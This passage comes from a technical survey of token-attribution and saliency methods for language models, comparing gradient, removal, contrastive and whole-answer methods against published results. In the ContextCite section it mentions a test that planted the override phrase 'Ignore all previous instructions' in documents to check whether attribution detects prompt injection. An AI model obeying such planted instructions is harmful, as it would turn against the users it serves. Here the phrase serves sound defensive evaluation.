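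This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of token scores would be. Five explanations of one answer may match it about equally well, and small errors would then scramble their ranking. The two methods also ran on different software versions of the model, which answered 71% and 67% of the questions correctly, so the methods may not always have explained the same answer.

Another result from Admoni and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though. They fine-tuned the models to prefer explanations that matched the answer according to one method. The match improved when measured with that method, but the improvement largely disappeared when measured with the other. They conclude, plausibly, that each method measures a different kind of importance. Leave-one-out and Shapley values also disagree about "Japan" in the Tokyo example, and both are correct by their own definitions. Disagreement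 therefore doesn't prove that either map is wrong. But it does mean that "the model relied on this word" isn't a single claim that both maps could confirm, which is a problem for anyone who uses only one method.

A single method can also rank tokens differently when the model changes slightly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes ten variants of one model, made by adding small random changes to its weights, with tokens ranked by the average attention they received. Across ten sentences, the average rank correlation between variants was 0.64. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% had a flip rate above 10%, where a flip means that the two tokens swap order between variants. The maps aren't necessarily wrong, because the variants may process the sentences differently. But a map made for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

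### What the model did with the words

Suppose two models return the same probabilities for every text, but to complete "7 + 5 =", one looks up a memorised answer and the other adds the numbers. Both depend on "7" and "5". Every removal method gives them identical maps because it uses only their outputs. So does every method with implementation invariance, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues wanted all attribution methods to have. The property makes sense if a map is meant to describe the function a network computes, but it prevents the map from showing how the network computes it.

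Researchers who study circuits, the groups of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that carry out a task together, want to know how the model used its inputs, which a saliency map doesn't show. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) summarises Rudin's argument that highlights in general have this problem, because they mark the relevant inputs without showing how the model used them.

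Flow methods look inside the network, but they lose most of that detail when they add up the routes to get one score per token. For example, when a model has to name the person who receives a gift, a map could highlight both the giver and the recipient, but it couldn't show how the model ruled out the giver, which is the interesting part of the task.

This objection seems to me decisive against using a map as evidence of reasoning, but irrelevant to many other uses. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola traced an unwanted "tu" to the word "However", knowing the word was enough to find the fault in the training data, without knowing which attention heads were involved.

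### Whether highlights help readers

A map could help people decide when to believe a model even if it explains the model poorly. Pafla and colleagues tested this with 136 people. Each person saw eight questions about short passages, along with an answer to each, and judged whether the answers were right. The participants didn't know that half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw highlights on the 15 words that an attribution method scored highest, while others saw highlights made by people, only the answer highlighted, or no highlights.

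| Highlights | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 80.8% |
| None | 79.2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.5% |
| Made by people | 71.9% |
| Answer only | 71.7% |

The differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.28). With about 15 people per condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge. The study also used BERT, which picked its answers out of the passage instead of writing them, so the result applies only loosely to generated text.

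More worryingly, people judged 95% of the right answers correctly but only 52% of the wrong ones across all conditions, including some with written explanations. People who trusted the system more did worse (a correlation of −0.38), although distrust was bound to help when half of the answers were wrong. People shown the Integrated Gradients maps gave them the lowest ratings for helpfulness and took longer, but had the highest accuracy. Pafla and colleagues speculate that an unconvincing map made them read the passage more carefully. If so, a map that looks better to readers could make them worse at catching errors.

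They also suspect confirmation bias, in which people approve of a map when it marks the words they would have marked themselves. They noticed this in their own reactions while preparing the study, and they advise designers not to call saliency maps explanations.

*HoT* (2025) tested highlights on text that a language model wrote. The model marked the facts in its reasoning that came from the question, so these highlights weren't attribution scores. Over 240 judgements, people who saw the highlights took 47 seconds on average, about 15 seconds less than people who saw plain reasoning. They recognised correct answers 84% of the time, compared with 79% without highlights, but they noticed wrong answers only 55% of the time, which was worse than without highlights. The highlights seem to have made people more willing to agree with the model.

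Written explanations can have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers. None of these three experiments showed people attribution scores for model-written text. Studies of maps that use a foil, and of MExGen, a method for explaining whole answers, come closer to doing so. The assumption that shading the prompt helps people catch a chatbot's errors still needs direct evidence.

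### A narrower question

Nguyen replies to the sceptics that a map can be adequate once someone has stated the question it answers, because it can then be judged right or wrong. Stating the question takes five choices, including the output score and the tokens that may receive credit.

Nguyen's own results give this some support. On the mixture-of-experts model where Integrated Gradients failed completeness so badly, removing tokens in the order the map ranked them lowered the target's score more than removing them in random order for 91% of targets. Adding tokens back in the map's order did better than random for 78%. The size of the completeness error was only weakly correlated with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). The scores were therefore useless as shares of the output, but their order still carried information about which tokens mattered.

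A ranking that beats a random order can still put the wrong token first, but it is good enough for deciding what to test. For example, a gradient map of a long prompt might point to three suspicious phrases. Rerunning the model once for each phrase, with that phrase removed, then shows whether it made a difference, though the result may depend on what replaces the phrase.

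## Which output score the map explains

Someone who asks why a model wrote "noir" may want to know why it wrote an adjective, why it chose black over brown, or why it was so confident. These questions have different answers, and a map made for one can mislead about the others. Nguyen therefore asks every claim about importance to state five things. For the French example, one possible set is:

| Choice | Example for "noir" |
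|---|---|
| Score | the log-probability of "noir" |
| What is held fixed | the words "Le chien est" |
| Output | the single token "noir" |
| Generation process | left to right, one token at a time |
| Features that may receive importance | the words of the English prompt |

Changing any row changes what the map explains. For example, if "Le chien est" can also receive importance, the map explains the model's next token using all the preceding text, so it no longer isolates the prompt's effect. The process row matters for diffusion models, which have no next token, so a map might instead explain a partly finished text.

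Even with all five choices fixed, the map depends on the method. In the Tokyo example, leave-one-out can give "Japan" a score of 0 while Shapley values give it 0.4. A complete claim about a token's importance therefore also has to name the method.

### Logit, log-probability or probability

The score looks like a technical detail, since a higher logit, a higher log-probability and a higher probability all seem to mean that the model favours the token more. But the log-probability also depends on every other token's logit:

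log p(target) = z_target − log Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The derivative of the last term is an average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by probability, so

gradient of log p(target) = gradient of z_target − Σ_v p(v) × gradient of z_v

In the earlier example, "noir", "brun" and "blanc" have probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If a small change to one prompt word raises all three logits by 0.1, a logit map marks that word as important, but the log-probability of "noir" doesn't change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the change raises only the logit of "noir" by 0.1, the log-probability rises by about 0.1 × (1 − 0.84) = 0.016. A log-probability map therefore marks a word as important only if it changes the logit of "noir" relative to those of its competitors, and the map's gradients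 shrink towards zero as the probability of "noir" approaches 1.

The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by p(target). For a given input, that factor is the same for every prompt token, so plain gradient maps of the two scores rank the tokens identically. Leave-one-out maps also give both scores the same ranking, because the removal that lowers the probability most also lowers its logarithm most. The rankings can differ only when a method combines results from several altered inputs, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do.

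Nguyen measured the differences with Integrated Gradients on 120 questions, using the mixture-of-experts model from the routing test. For each generated token, the comparison covered three rankings of the prompt tokens:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

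The maps for log-probability and probability are the least similar pair, even though the two scores always rank candidate outputs in the same order. Some of this disagreement may be numerical error, because the Integrated Gradients attributions did not add up properly on this model. An ordinary model might show closer agreement, but this result is a reason not to treat the three scores as interchangeable.

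Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the most direct case against explaining a logit by itself. Adding the same function g(x) of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, which could be anything. Two models that behave identically can therefore have completely different logit maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering an image classifier so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of the picture. Logit maps meant to locate a soccer ball became badly distorted, while maps of the probability didn't change.

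Ordinary training doesn't add such a function on purpose, and Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients look as sensible as they do. They suggest that a logit also reflects how typical the input is of its class, which would give it information beyond the choice between classes. A logit's gradient also doesn't vanish merely because the model is confident, which is a practical advantage.

Studies of image classification disagree about whether to explain logits or probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, especially for Integrated Gradients, but makes an exception for Grad-CAM, a method based on a network's later layers, because its gradients can vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found roughly the reverse, with methods like Grad-CAM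 doing better on probabilities and methods like Integrated Gradients doing better on logits. Neither result settles the question for text. Log-probability seems the safest default for a generated token, because it doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit, and it is easy to interpret. In the method of Shilpika and colleagues, for instance, a score of 0.69 means that the answer is about twice as probable with the token as with the average substitute.

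### Choosing a foil

The gradient of the log-probability can also be written as a set of comparisons:

gradient of log p(target) = Σ_v p(v) × (gradient of z_target − gradient of z_v)

For "noir", this gives the comparison with "brun" a weight of 0.11 and the comparison with "blanc" 0.04. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the matching result for Grad-CAM maps of a probability. A log-probability map therefore already contrasts the target with its alternatives, but it combines all the contrasts in one map.

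A contrastive map picks out one of them. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, explain the target's score minus the score of a foil:

f(x) = z_target − z_foil

The difference between the two log-probabilities is exactly the same, because the sum over the vocabulary cancels. So does any function added to all the logits, which removes Srinivas and Fleuret's objection. (A difference between the two probabilities is also unaffected by such a function, but it doesn't equal the difference between the logits.)

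Suppose a model continues "The keys" with "are", and the words before it have these invented effects on two logits:

| Word | Effect on "are" | Effect on "is" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| keys | +2 | −1 | 3 |

The plain map for "are" ranks "the" highest. The contrastive map gives "the" a score of 0 and "keys" a score of 3, which is what someone asking why the verb is plural wants to know. Neither map is wrong, since "the" did raise the logit of "are".

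Yin and Neubig adapted the gradient norm, input times gradient and occlusion in this way. With the two signed methods, input times gradient and occlusion, you can make a map for each token and subtract one from the other. With the gradient norm, you have to subtract the gradients before taking the length, because two gradients of equal length may point in different directions.

Their main example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Input times gradient gives the highest score to "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. When the map instead explains why GPT-2 preferred "barking" to "crying", "dog" stands out, and when the alternative is "walking", "stop" does, presumably because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

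### Grammar tests and a user study

Yin and Neubig tested the maps more broadly on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". They used simple rules to mark the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "teenagers". Across 12 types of sentence, contrastive maps generally ranked this word higher than plain maps did, both on GPT-2 and on GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. Plain maps sometimes did no better than random scores. The advantage of contrastive maps tended to grow with the distance between the marked word and the target.

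These models are now old. The test's design also favours contrastive maps, because each pair already supplies the one foil that isolates the grammatical rule. The test also measures plausibility, since a model could have chosen "themselves" for a reason other than that rule.

Yin and Neubig's user study tested whether maps help people predict a model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Yin and Neubig collected 4,000 guesses and arranged the examples so that GPT-2 was right half the time.

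| Map shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Maps rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | |
| Input times gradient | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive input times gradient | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Occlusion | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive occlusion | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The paper reports that contrast significantly improved accuracy after allowing for differences between participants and word pairs. The improvement was very small, about 13 more correct guesses out of 800 for input times gradient and 12 for occlusion, and a simple comparison of the percentages wouldn't reach significance. For occlusion, contrast made the maps seem much more useful, but they weren't much more informative. When GPT-2 was wrong, people's guesses were close to chance even with the contrastive maps.

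### When no foil is obvious

In the grammar tests, the foil is the ungrammatical word. Open-ended text has no equivalent rule for choosing a foil, and a user who tries several may keep the map that looks best. An unlikely foil is a poor choice because contrasting "noir" with "Tuesday" mostly explains why the model continued in French.

Yin and Neubig provide some evidence that the exact foil often matters less than what type of word it is. They fixed a target, used each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens as the foil in turn, and grouped the foils whose maps were similar. One group for the target "he" consisted of female pronouns, and one for "man" contained inanimate nouns such as "ship" and "glass". The target "black" had one group of colours and another of words like "Asian" and "English", so the question of why the model wrote "black" has at least two answers.

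A mistake offers a more natural foil, the token that would have avoided it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to find such pairs in 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four public benchmarks. Their procedure was strict:

1. Four language models each propose the earliest token at which the answer went wrong.
2. Where at least two agree, human annotators check the proposal.
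3. The foil is the highest-ranked alternative that leads to a correct answer when it replaces the wrong token.
4. The wrong token's logit must exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a clean pair |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (long tasks for agents) | 300 | 17.0% |
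| MATH (mathematics) | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% |

About four failures in five therefore had no usable pair. A looser rule for foils would yield more pairs, but a foil that doesn't repair the answer is weaker evidence of what went wrong. Many failures may also have no single wrong token, because the error builds up over several steps.

For the clean pairs, Tan and colleagues applied AttnLRP to the difference between the two logits. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare with no commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. In its map, the word "commas" in the instruction did not favour "and" over the comma, whereas in a larger model's map for the same text it clearly did. Too little weight on a relevant word was also the most common pattern in the failures.

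In three of the benchmarks, the maps showed a recognisable problem in most of the clean cases. On MATH, a substantial share of the cases stayed unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced scores through the layers. One model, approximating 1.0175 to the power of 20, wrote "1.4" and then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Highlighting the digits of the question can't show where that calculation failed.

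People judged what counted as a recognisable problem, so those results partly measure plausibility. Masking the highest-scoring tokens gives stronger evidence, because masking about two per case, on average, was enough to stop the model from predicting the wrong token. This supports the maps for the failures that passed the filter, but doesn't show whether they are right for the other failures.

### Explaining the whole distribution

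You can avoid choosing a foil by explaining the model's whole prediction. Liu and colleagues' gradient methods, called Jacobian Scopes, each explain a different property of the output. Semantic Scope explains the target's logit using the norm of its gradient, Fisher Scope explains the next-token distribution, and Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence.

Fisher Scope starts from the model's final vector, which determines all the logits. It finds the direction in which a small change to this vector would alter the next-token distribution most, then scores each earlier token by how far a small change to its embedding could move the vector in that direction. A full measure of this sensitivity would add up many directions, but using 256 improved the results only marginally over using one.

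Fisher Scope is closely related to contrastive maps. If only two tokens are possible, the most sensitive direction is the difference between the two fixed vectors that produce their logits. Fisher Scope then ranks the earlier tokens by the gradient norm of z_target − z_foil, as a contrastive map would. With more candidates, the model's probabilities determine which differences count, so the user doesn't have to name a foil.

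Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small Llama model translating Dante. "Mondo" has an obvious equivalent, "world", and the map links the two words. When a phrase has no word-for-word translation, the model divides probability among several wordings, and the map spreads over much of the source phrase. A map for only the word ranked first would explain just one of those wordings.

Temperature Scope scores each token by how strongly it affects the length of the final vector. Doubling that length without changing the vector's direction doubles every logit, so the logits 6, 4 and 3 become 12, 8 and 6, and the probability of "noir" rises from 0.84 to 0.98. When the model continued a chaotic series of numbers, the high scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. For a random walk, where old patterns don't help predict the next value, they fell mainly on recent values.

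In the removal tests where these two methods did well, Liu and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability. Methods that ignore the target matched or beat methods designed to explain it. On English passages with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Temperature Scope scored 1.86, input times gradient 1.72 and Semantic Scope 1.68. On the smallest Llama model, Temperature Scope's lead over Semantic Scope was very small, at 1.32 against 1.30.

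Liu and colleagues conclude that the words that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. But part of Fisher Scope's advantage may come from a mismatch between Semantic Scope and the test. Semantic Scope explains a logit, while the test measures a log-probability, which also depends on the competing tokens. Fisher Scope takes those tokens into account. Comparing it with a gradient map of the log-probability would be fairer.

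These methods suit a token with many acceptable alternatives. They can't explain one particular choice, because the map is the same for "noir" and "brun".

### Which generated tokens need a map

Even with a well-chosen score, a long answer has hundreds of maps, and few are worth reading. Tan and colleagues look only at the first wrong token, which requires knowing that the answer is wrong. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) presents PECoRe, a framework that can select tokens in any answer. It finds the generated tokens that depend on a chosen piece of context and maps only those.

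In their experiments, the context is the sentences before the one being translated. PECoRe works like this:

1. Translate the sentence with the context present.
2. Remove the context and, by teacher forcing, run the model over the same translation.
3. At each token, measure how much the predicted distribution changed.
4. Select the tokens where the change is unusually large, for example more than one standard deviation above the translation's average.
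5. For each selected token, find what the model would have written there without the context, and use it as the foil in a map of the context.

PECoRe uses the token the model would prefer without the earlier context as the foil, so the user doesn't have to choose one. For example, when a model translates "Are they at the hotel?" into French and an earlier sentence shows that "they" are women, it writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?". Without that sentence, the model prefers the masculine "ils" after the same "Sont-". PECoRe selects "elles" as the token to explain, uses "ils" as the foil, and looks for the words in the earlier sentence that made the difference.

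But the formula in the paper has a flaw. It takes the gradient of the probability of "elles" with context minus the probability of "ils" without context. The second probability doesn't depend on the context words, so its gradient with respect to them is zero and the foil has no effect on the result. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) computes both probabilities with the context present, which restores the contrast.

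For step 3, Sarti and colleagues compared several measures on 650 English–French translations in which people had marked the words that depend on context. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses the whole distribution, did as well as or better than measures that use only the chosen token's probability. The share of a gradient map that falls on the context did poorly. A model can evidently draw heavily on the context when predicting a token without the context changing the prediction, so saliency maps are a bad way to decide which tokens to explain.

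The results on unmarked text are the best argument for the approach, because they include errors nobody would have thought to look for. One model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe traced this to "10:00", a kick-off time in the previous sentence. Another model referred to a king and a noblewoman with the feminine "elles", although French uses the masculine for a mixed group. The map linked this error to an earlier mention of a "mob of market women".

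Qi and colleagues use the same two steps to add citations to answers based on retrieved documents. The method cites a document if its words score highly for a token that depends on the documents. Across five languages, the citations matched human judgements in 86.7% of cases with a token-selection threshold set using 142 annotated examples, and in 83.4% without those examples. A separate model with 11 billion parameters, trained to judge whether one text supports another, reached 84.2% with machine translation. However, the annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, not whether the model used it, and a model can give a supported answer from memory.

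Selecting tokens this way suits questions about a specific source. With the invented fact in a summary, for example, removing the source document might hardly change the model's prediction of the false word. PECoRe would then make no map for that word, but the small change would suggest that the document wasn't responsible. That inference can be wrong if the document influenced the words just before the error, because teacher forcing keeps those words in place when the document is removed.

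## Explaining a whole answer instead of one token

Most users would want to know why a model gave its whole answer rather than why it wrote one token, such as "noir". An answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each with its own saliency map. To get one map for the whole answer, researchers either add up the per-token scores or choose a single number that describes the answer and explain that number. For several methods, the two approaches give the same result.

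### Adding up the table

Explaining a whole answer requires combining scores across both the rows and the columns of the attribution table. The columns are prompt tokens, and their scores are usually added to give scores for words and then for sentences. With Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, each sum is still the group's share of the total, so completeness is preserved. But adding favours long sentences. A sentence of thirty tokens that score 0.1 each gets 3.0, while a sentence of five tokens that score 0.5 each gets 2.5, so the longer sentence ranks higher even though its average score per token is a fifth of the other's.

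Adding up the leave-one-out scores of individual tokens doesn't give a valid score for a sentence. In the Tokyo example, "Japan" and "yen" each score 0, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.8. Scoring a sentence by removal requires removing the whole sentence at once.

The simplest way to combine the rows is row attribution, which adds the rows of all the generated tokens and keeps only the prompt columns. For the French table in the first section, this gives "dog" 1.10, "is" 0.65, "black" 0.60 and "The" 0.55. "Black" had the highest score for "noir" but comes third for the whole sentence.

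Each row in that table adds up to 1, which gives every generated token equal weight. Without this scaling, the sum of the rows has a more precise meaning, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the answer. Adding the rows of input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values or leave-one-out then gives exactly the same map as explaining the answer's log-probability directly. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to adapt PartitionSHAP, a version of Shapley values that returns separate scores for each output token. *ICX360* (2025), which describes a toolkit for explaining language models, lists the SHAP library as unable to explain a full answer, but adding up the library's scores for each output token provides that explanation.

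Gradient norms are an exception because adding them ignores the gradients' directions. If two generated tokens have gradients of length 3 in opposite directions, the norms add up to 6, but the gradient of the summed log-probability is zero.

### When one odd word dominates

The answer's log-probability is a common choice of score. Admoni and colleagues, for example, use it with both LIME and Integrated Gradients, and leave punctuation and formatting marks out of the map. But because logarithms measure ratios, one improbable token can outweigh the rest of the answer in this score.

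Suppose a model summarises two articles about a bridge and writes "This erstwhile marvel opened in 1932". Article A gives the date, while article B's old-fashioned prose makes "erstwhile" more likely. The probabilities here are invented, and the other tokens don't change.

| | Both articles | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "erstwhile" | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Probability of "1932" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
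| Fall in the answer's log-probability | | 1.10 | 2.30 |

Article B gets twice the score of article A for changing the probability of one ornamental word, "erstwhile", by less than a percentage point. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log-probabilities instead of adding them, which makes answers of different lengths comparable. Within one answer, averaging divides every score by the same number, so B's score is still twice A's. Adding the falls in probability would put A far ahead, 0.6 to 0.009. But if the improbable word were a wrong name that the reader wanted to explain, this method would barely count the effect on it.

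### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score whole sentences of the documents in a prompt. They look for the sentences that led the model to write something, which may differ from those that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, nothing in the documents supports the claim, but the misread sentence still caused it. The method works like this:

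1. Generate an answer from the full documents and save it.
2. Delete a random set of sentences, each with a chance of one half, and compute the probability p of the saved answer given the rest.
3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a weighted sum better than a probability does.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 32 times.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the results. The weight of each sentence is its score.

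The fit uses LASSO, which chooses the weights w_i and a constant b to minimise

Σ_j (y_j − b − Σ_i w_i v_ij)² + λ Σ_i |w_i|

Here y_j is the log-odds in run j, and v_ij is 1 if that run kept sentence i and 0 if it didn't. The last term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly 0.

This penalty is why so few runs can be enough. One example, about the weather in Antarctica, has 98 sentences and 32 runs. With more unknowns than measurements, an ordinary fit could match the data perfectly with many different sets of weights. LASSO can still find the right weights if only a few sentences matter. To check whether that was true, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal at least doubled or halved the probability of a statement, and usually found only a handful, even in long documents. In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible, and the effect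 of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. An answer that drew slightly on forty sentences would be harder for LASSO to explain with so few runs.

As with ReAGent, removing random sets helps with repeated information. If two sentences contain the date, about a quarter of the runs remove both, but if five sentences contain it, only one run in 32 removes them all. The problem with improbable words remains because the probability of a long answer is so small that its log-odds and log-probability are almost equal.

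ContextCite can also explain a span, such as one sentence of the answer, by using the probability of that span alone and holding the earlier part of the answer fixed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it this way on answers by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that need facts from several documents, and news summaries. They ran the same two removal tests as for AT2. One removed the top one, three or five sentences, and the other removed random sets of sentences.

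With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norms, average attention and a measure of the similarity in meaning between each source sentence and the statement. More runs could improve it. When only one sentence is removed, ContextCite can at best tie with leave-one-out, which by definition finds the sentence with the largest effect. Both tests measure the effects of removal, which ContextCite was built to predict, so they favor it over methods that define importance differently.

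A test with planted instructions is more persuasive because the researchers knew the cause in advance. They hid text such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in the documents, and ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. In another test, Llama-3-8B was substantially better at classifying its own answers as correct or incorrect when given only the top-ranked sentences instead of the full documents.

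Each new answer needs a new set of runs. AT2, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the following year, avoids this by learning one set of coefficients for all answers.

### MExGen

ContextCite needs the probability of the saved answer, which many commercial models don't return. MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, also works when only text is available. It relies on what they call a scalarizer, a function that turns an output into a number. If probabilities are available, the number is the average log-probability per token. Otherwise the model writes a new answer to each altered prompt, and the scalarizer compares it with the original answer in one of several ways:

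- the similarity of the two answers' embeddings
- BERTScore, which matches the tokens of one answer to similar tokens in the other
- the probability that a separate summarising model, given the new answer, would write the original one
- the odds that one answer logically implies the other, according to a model trained to judge this.

MExGen saves model calls by first scoring large units, such as paragraphs or sentences, and then splitting only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. C-LIME, its version of LIME, uses ten altered prompts per unit. For a document of 50 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word would take 10,000 calls. Scoring the sentences takes 500. Splitting the top three into words leaves 47 sentences and 60 words, and scoring those takes another 1,070, for a total of 1,570.

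The search can miss important words if their sentence doesn't score highly at the start. C-LIME removes at most three units at a time, so in a long document it rarely removes both copies of a repeated fact. Both copies may then score too low for the search to examine them further.

In the 2024 version, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on two news summarisation datasets (XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail) and one dataset of questions about short passages (SQuAD). They removed the highest-scoring units first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the output score fell. A larger fall is better, and the numbers are comparable only within a row. L-SHAP is a version of Shapley values that varies only neighbouring units.

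| Dataset and model | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.4 |

The methods in the first three columns all use MExGen's sentences, phrases and words, while PartitionSHAP forms its own clusters of tokens. Even leave-one-out beats PartitionSHAP in three of the five rows, so part of MExGen's advantage probably comes from better units rather than a better way to score them. The models are small and old. The conference version, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), also reports that MExGen's explanations are more faithful than language models'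 explanations of their own answers.

For DistilBart on XSUM, maps based on log-probability ranked the units noticeably differently from maps based on text similarity. Among the similarity scores, BERTScore gave the rankings closest to those from log-probability, and C-LIME with BERTScore could beat PartitionSHAP when the test measured log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues still recommend log-probabilities wherever a model returns them, because maps based on them did well whichever score they used for testing.

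People, by contrast, preferred the BERTScore maps to the log-probability maps. In a survey, 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company compared maps for DistilBart's summaries of XSUM articles. With C-LIME, 54.5% thought the BERTScore map explained the summary better and 35.2% chose the log-probability map. With L-SHAP, the figures were 60.2% and 34.1%. The participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, but showed no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, even though PartitionSHAP did much worse in the removal test on the same model and dataset. Nor did they clearly prefer maps with phrases to maps of whole sentences (56.2% to 43.8%).

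Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that maps made from text alone may sometimes be no worse. The survey supports this only weakly, because participants judged how convincing the maps looked, and a similarity score may simply highlight the words that most resemble the summary.

### How similar is the new answer?

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) also compares regenerated answers, but with a simpler measure. It represents each answer by its word counts, with more weight on rare words, and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts. The similarity is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when the answers share no words. A prompt token's score is the average similarity when the prompt includes it minus the average when it doesn't.

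Word counts are a poor guide to meaning. With unweighted counts, "The drug is safe" has a similarity of 0.89 to "The drug is not safe" and 0 to "This medicine carries no risk". A word in the prompt that reverses the advice could therefore score lower than one that changes only the wording. Embeddings and BERTScore recognise paraphrases better, but a single number can't show which part of the answer changed. If the model samples its tokens, the answer can also change when the prompt hasn't.

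Despite its name, TokenSHAP doesn't generally compute Shapley values. It tries every prompt with exactly one token missing, then adds a random sample of other subsets. Without the extra subsets, it ranks tokens the same way as leave-one-out. As printed, the algorithm never draws any extra subsets, because it takes the smaller of two numbers where it seems to need the larger. With all subsets, its plain averages give the Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value but doesn't generally add up to the total.

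Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores don't depend on whether a word was inserted, so their gap should be close to 0. Whatever produced the 0.017 gap could also account for about half of TokenSHAP's. The test included no other attribution method.

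In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) avoid calling the language model again for each explanation. They collect prompts and answers from the model and train a network to give real pairs a low score, called energy, and mismatched pairs a high one. They then train a second network to select the prompt sentences that matter for a chosen sentence of the answer. The selected sentences should have low energy when paired with that answer sentence, and the remaining prompt sentences should have high energy.

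Training the new method takes 20,000 calls to the model, after which each map takes none. The paper's text-only version of LIME takes 1,000 calls per prompt, so the new method uses fewer calls in total after 20 prompts. Compared with a method that takes 32 calls per prompt, it would use fewer after 625 prompts.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Rezaee and colleagues measured how well the model reproduced a sentence from only the selected facts, minus how well it did without them. They judged reproduction by whether the new text implied the sentence, whether it contained a similar one, and the probability the model assigned to the original sentence.

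| Method | Implication | Similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaee and colleagues | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Matching text strings | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

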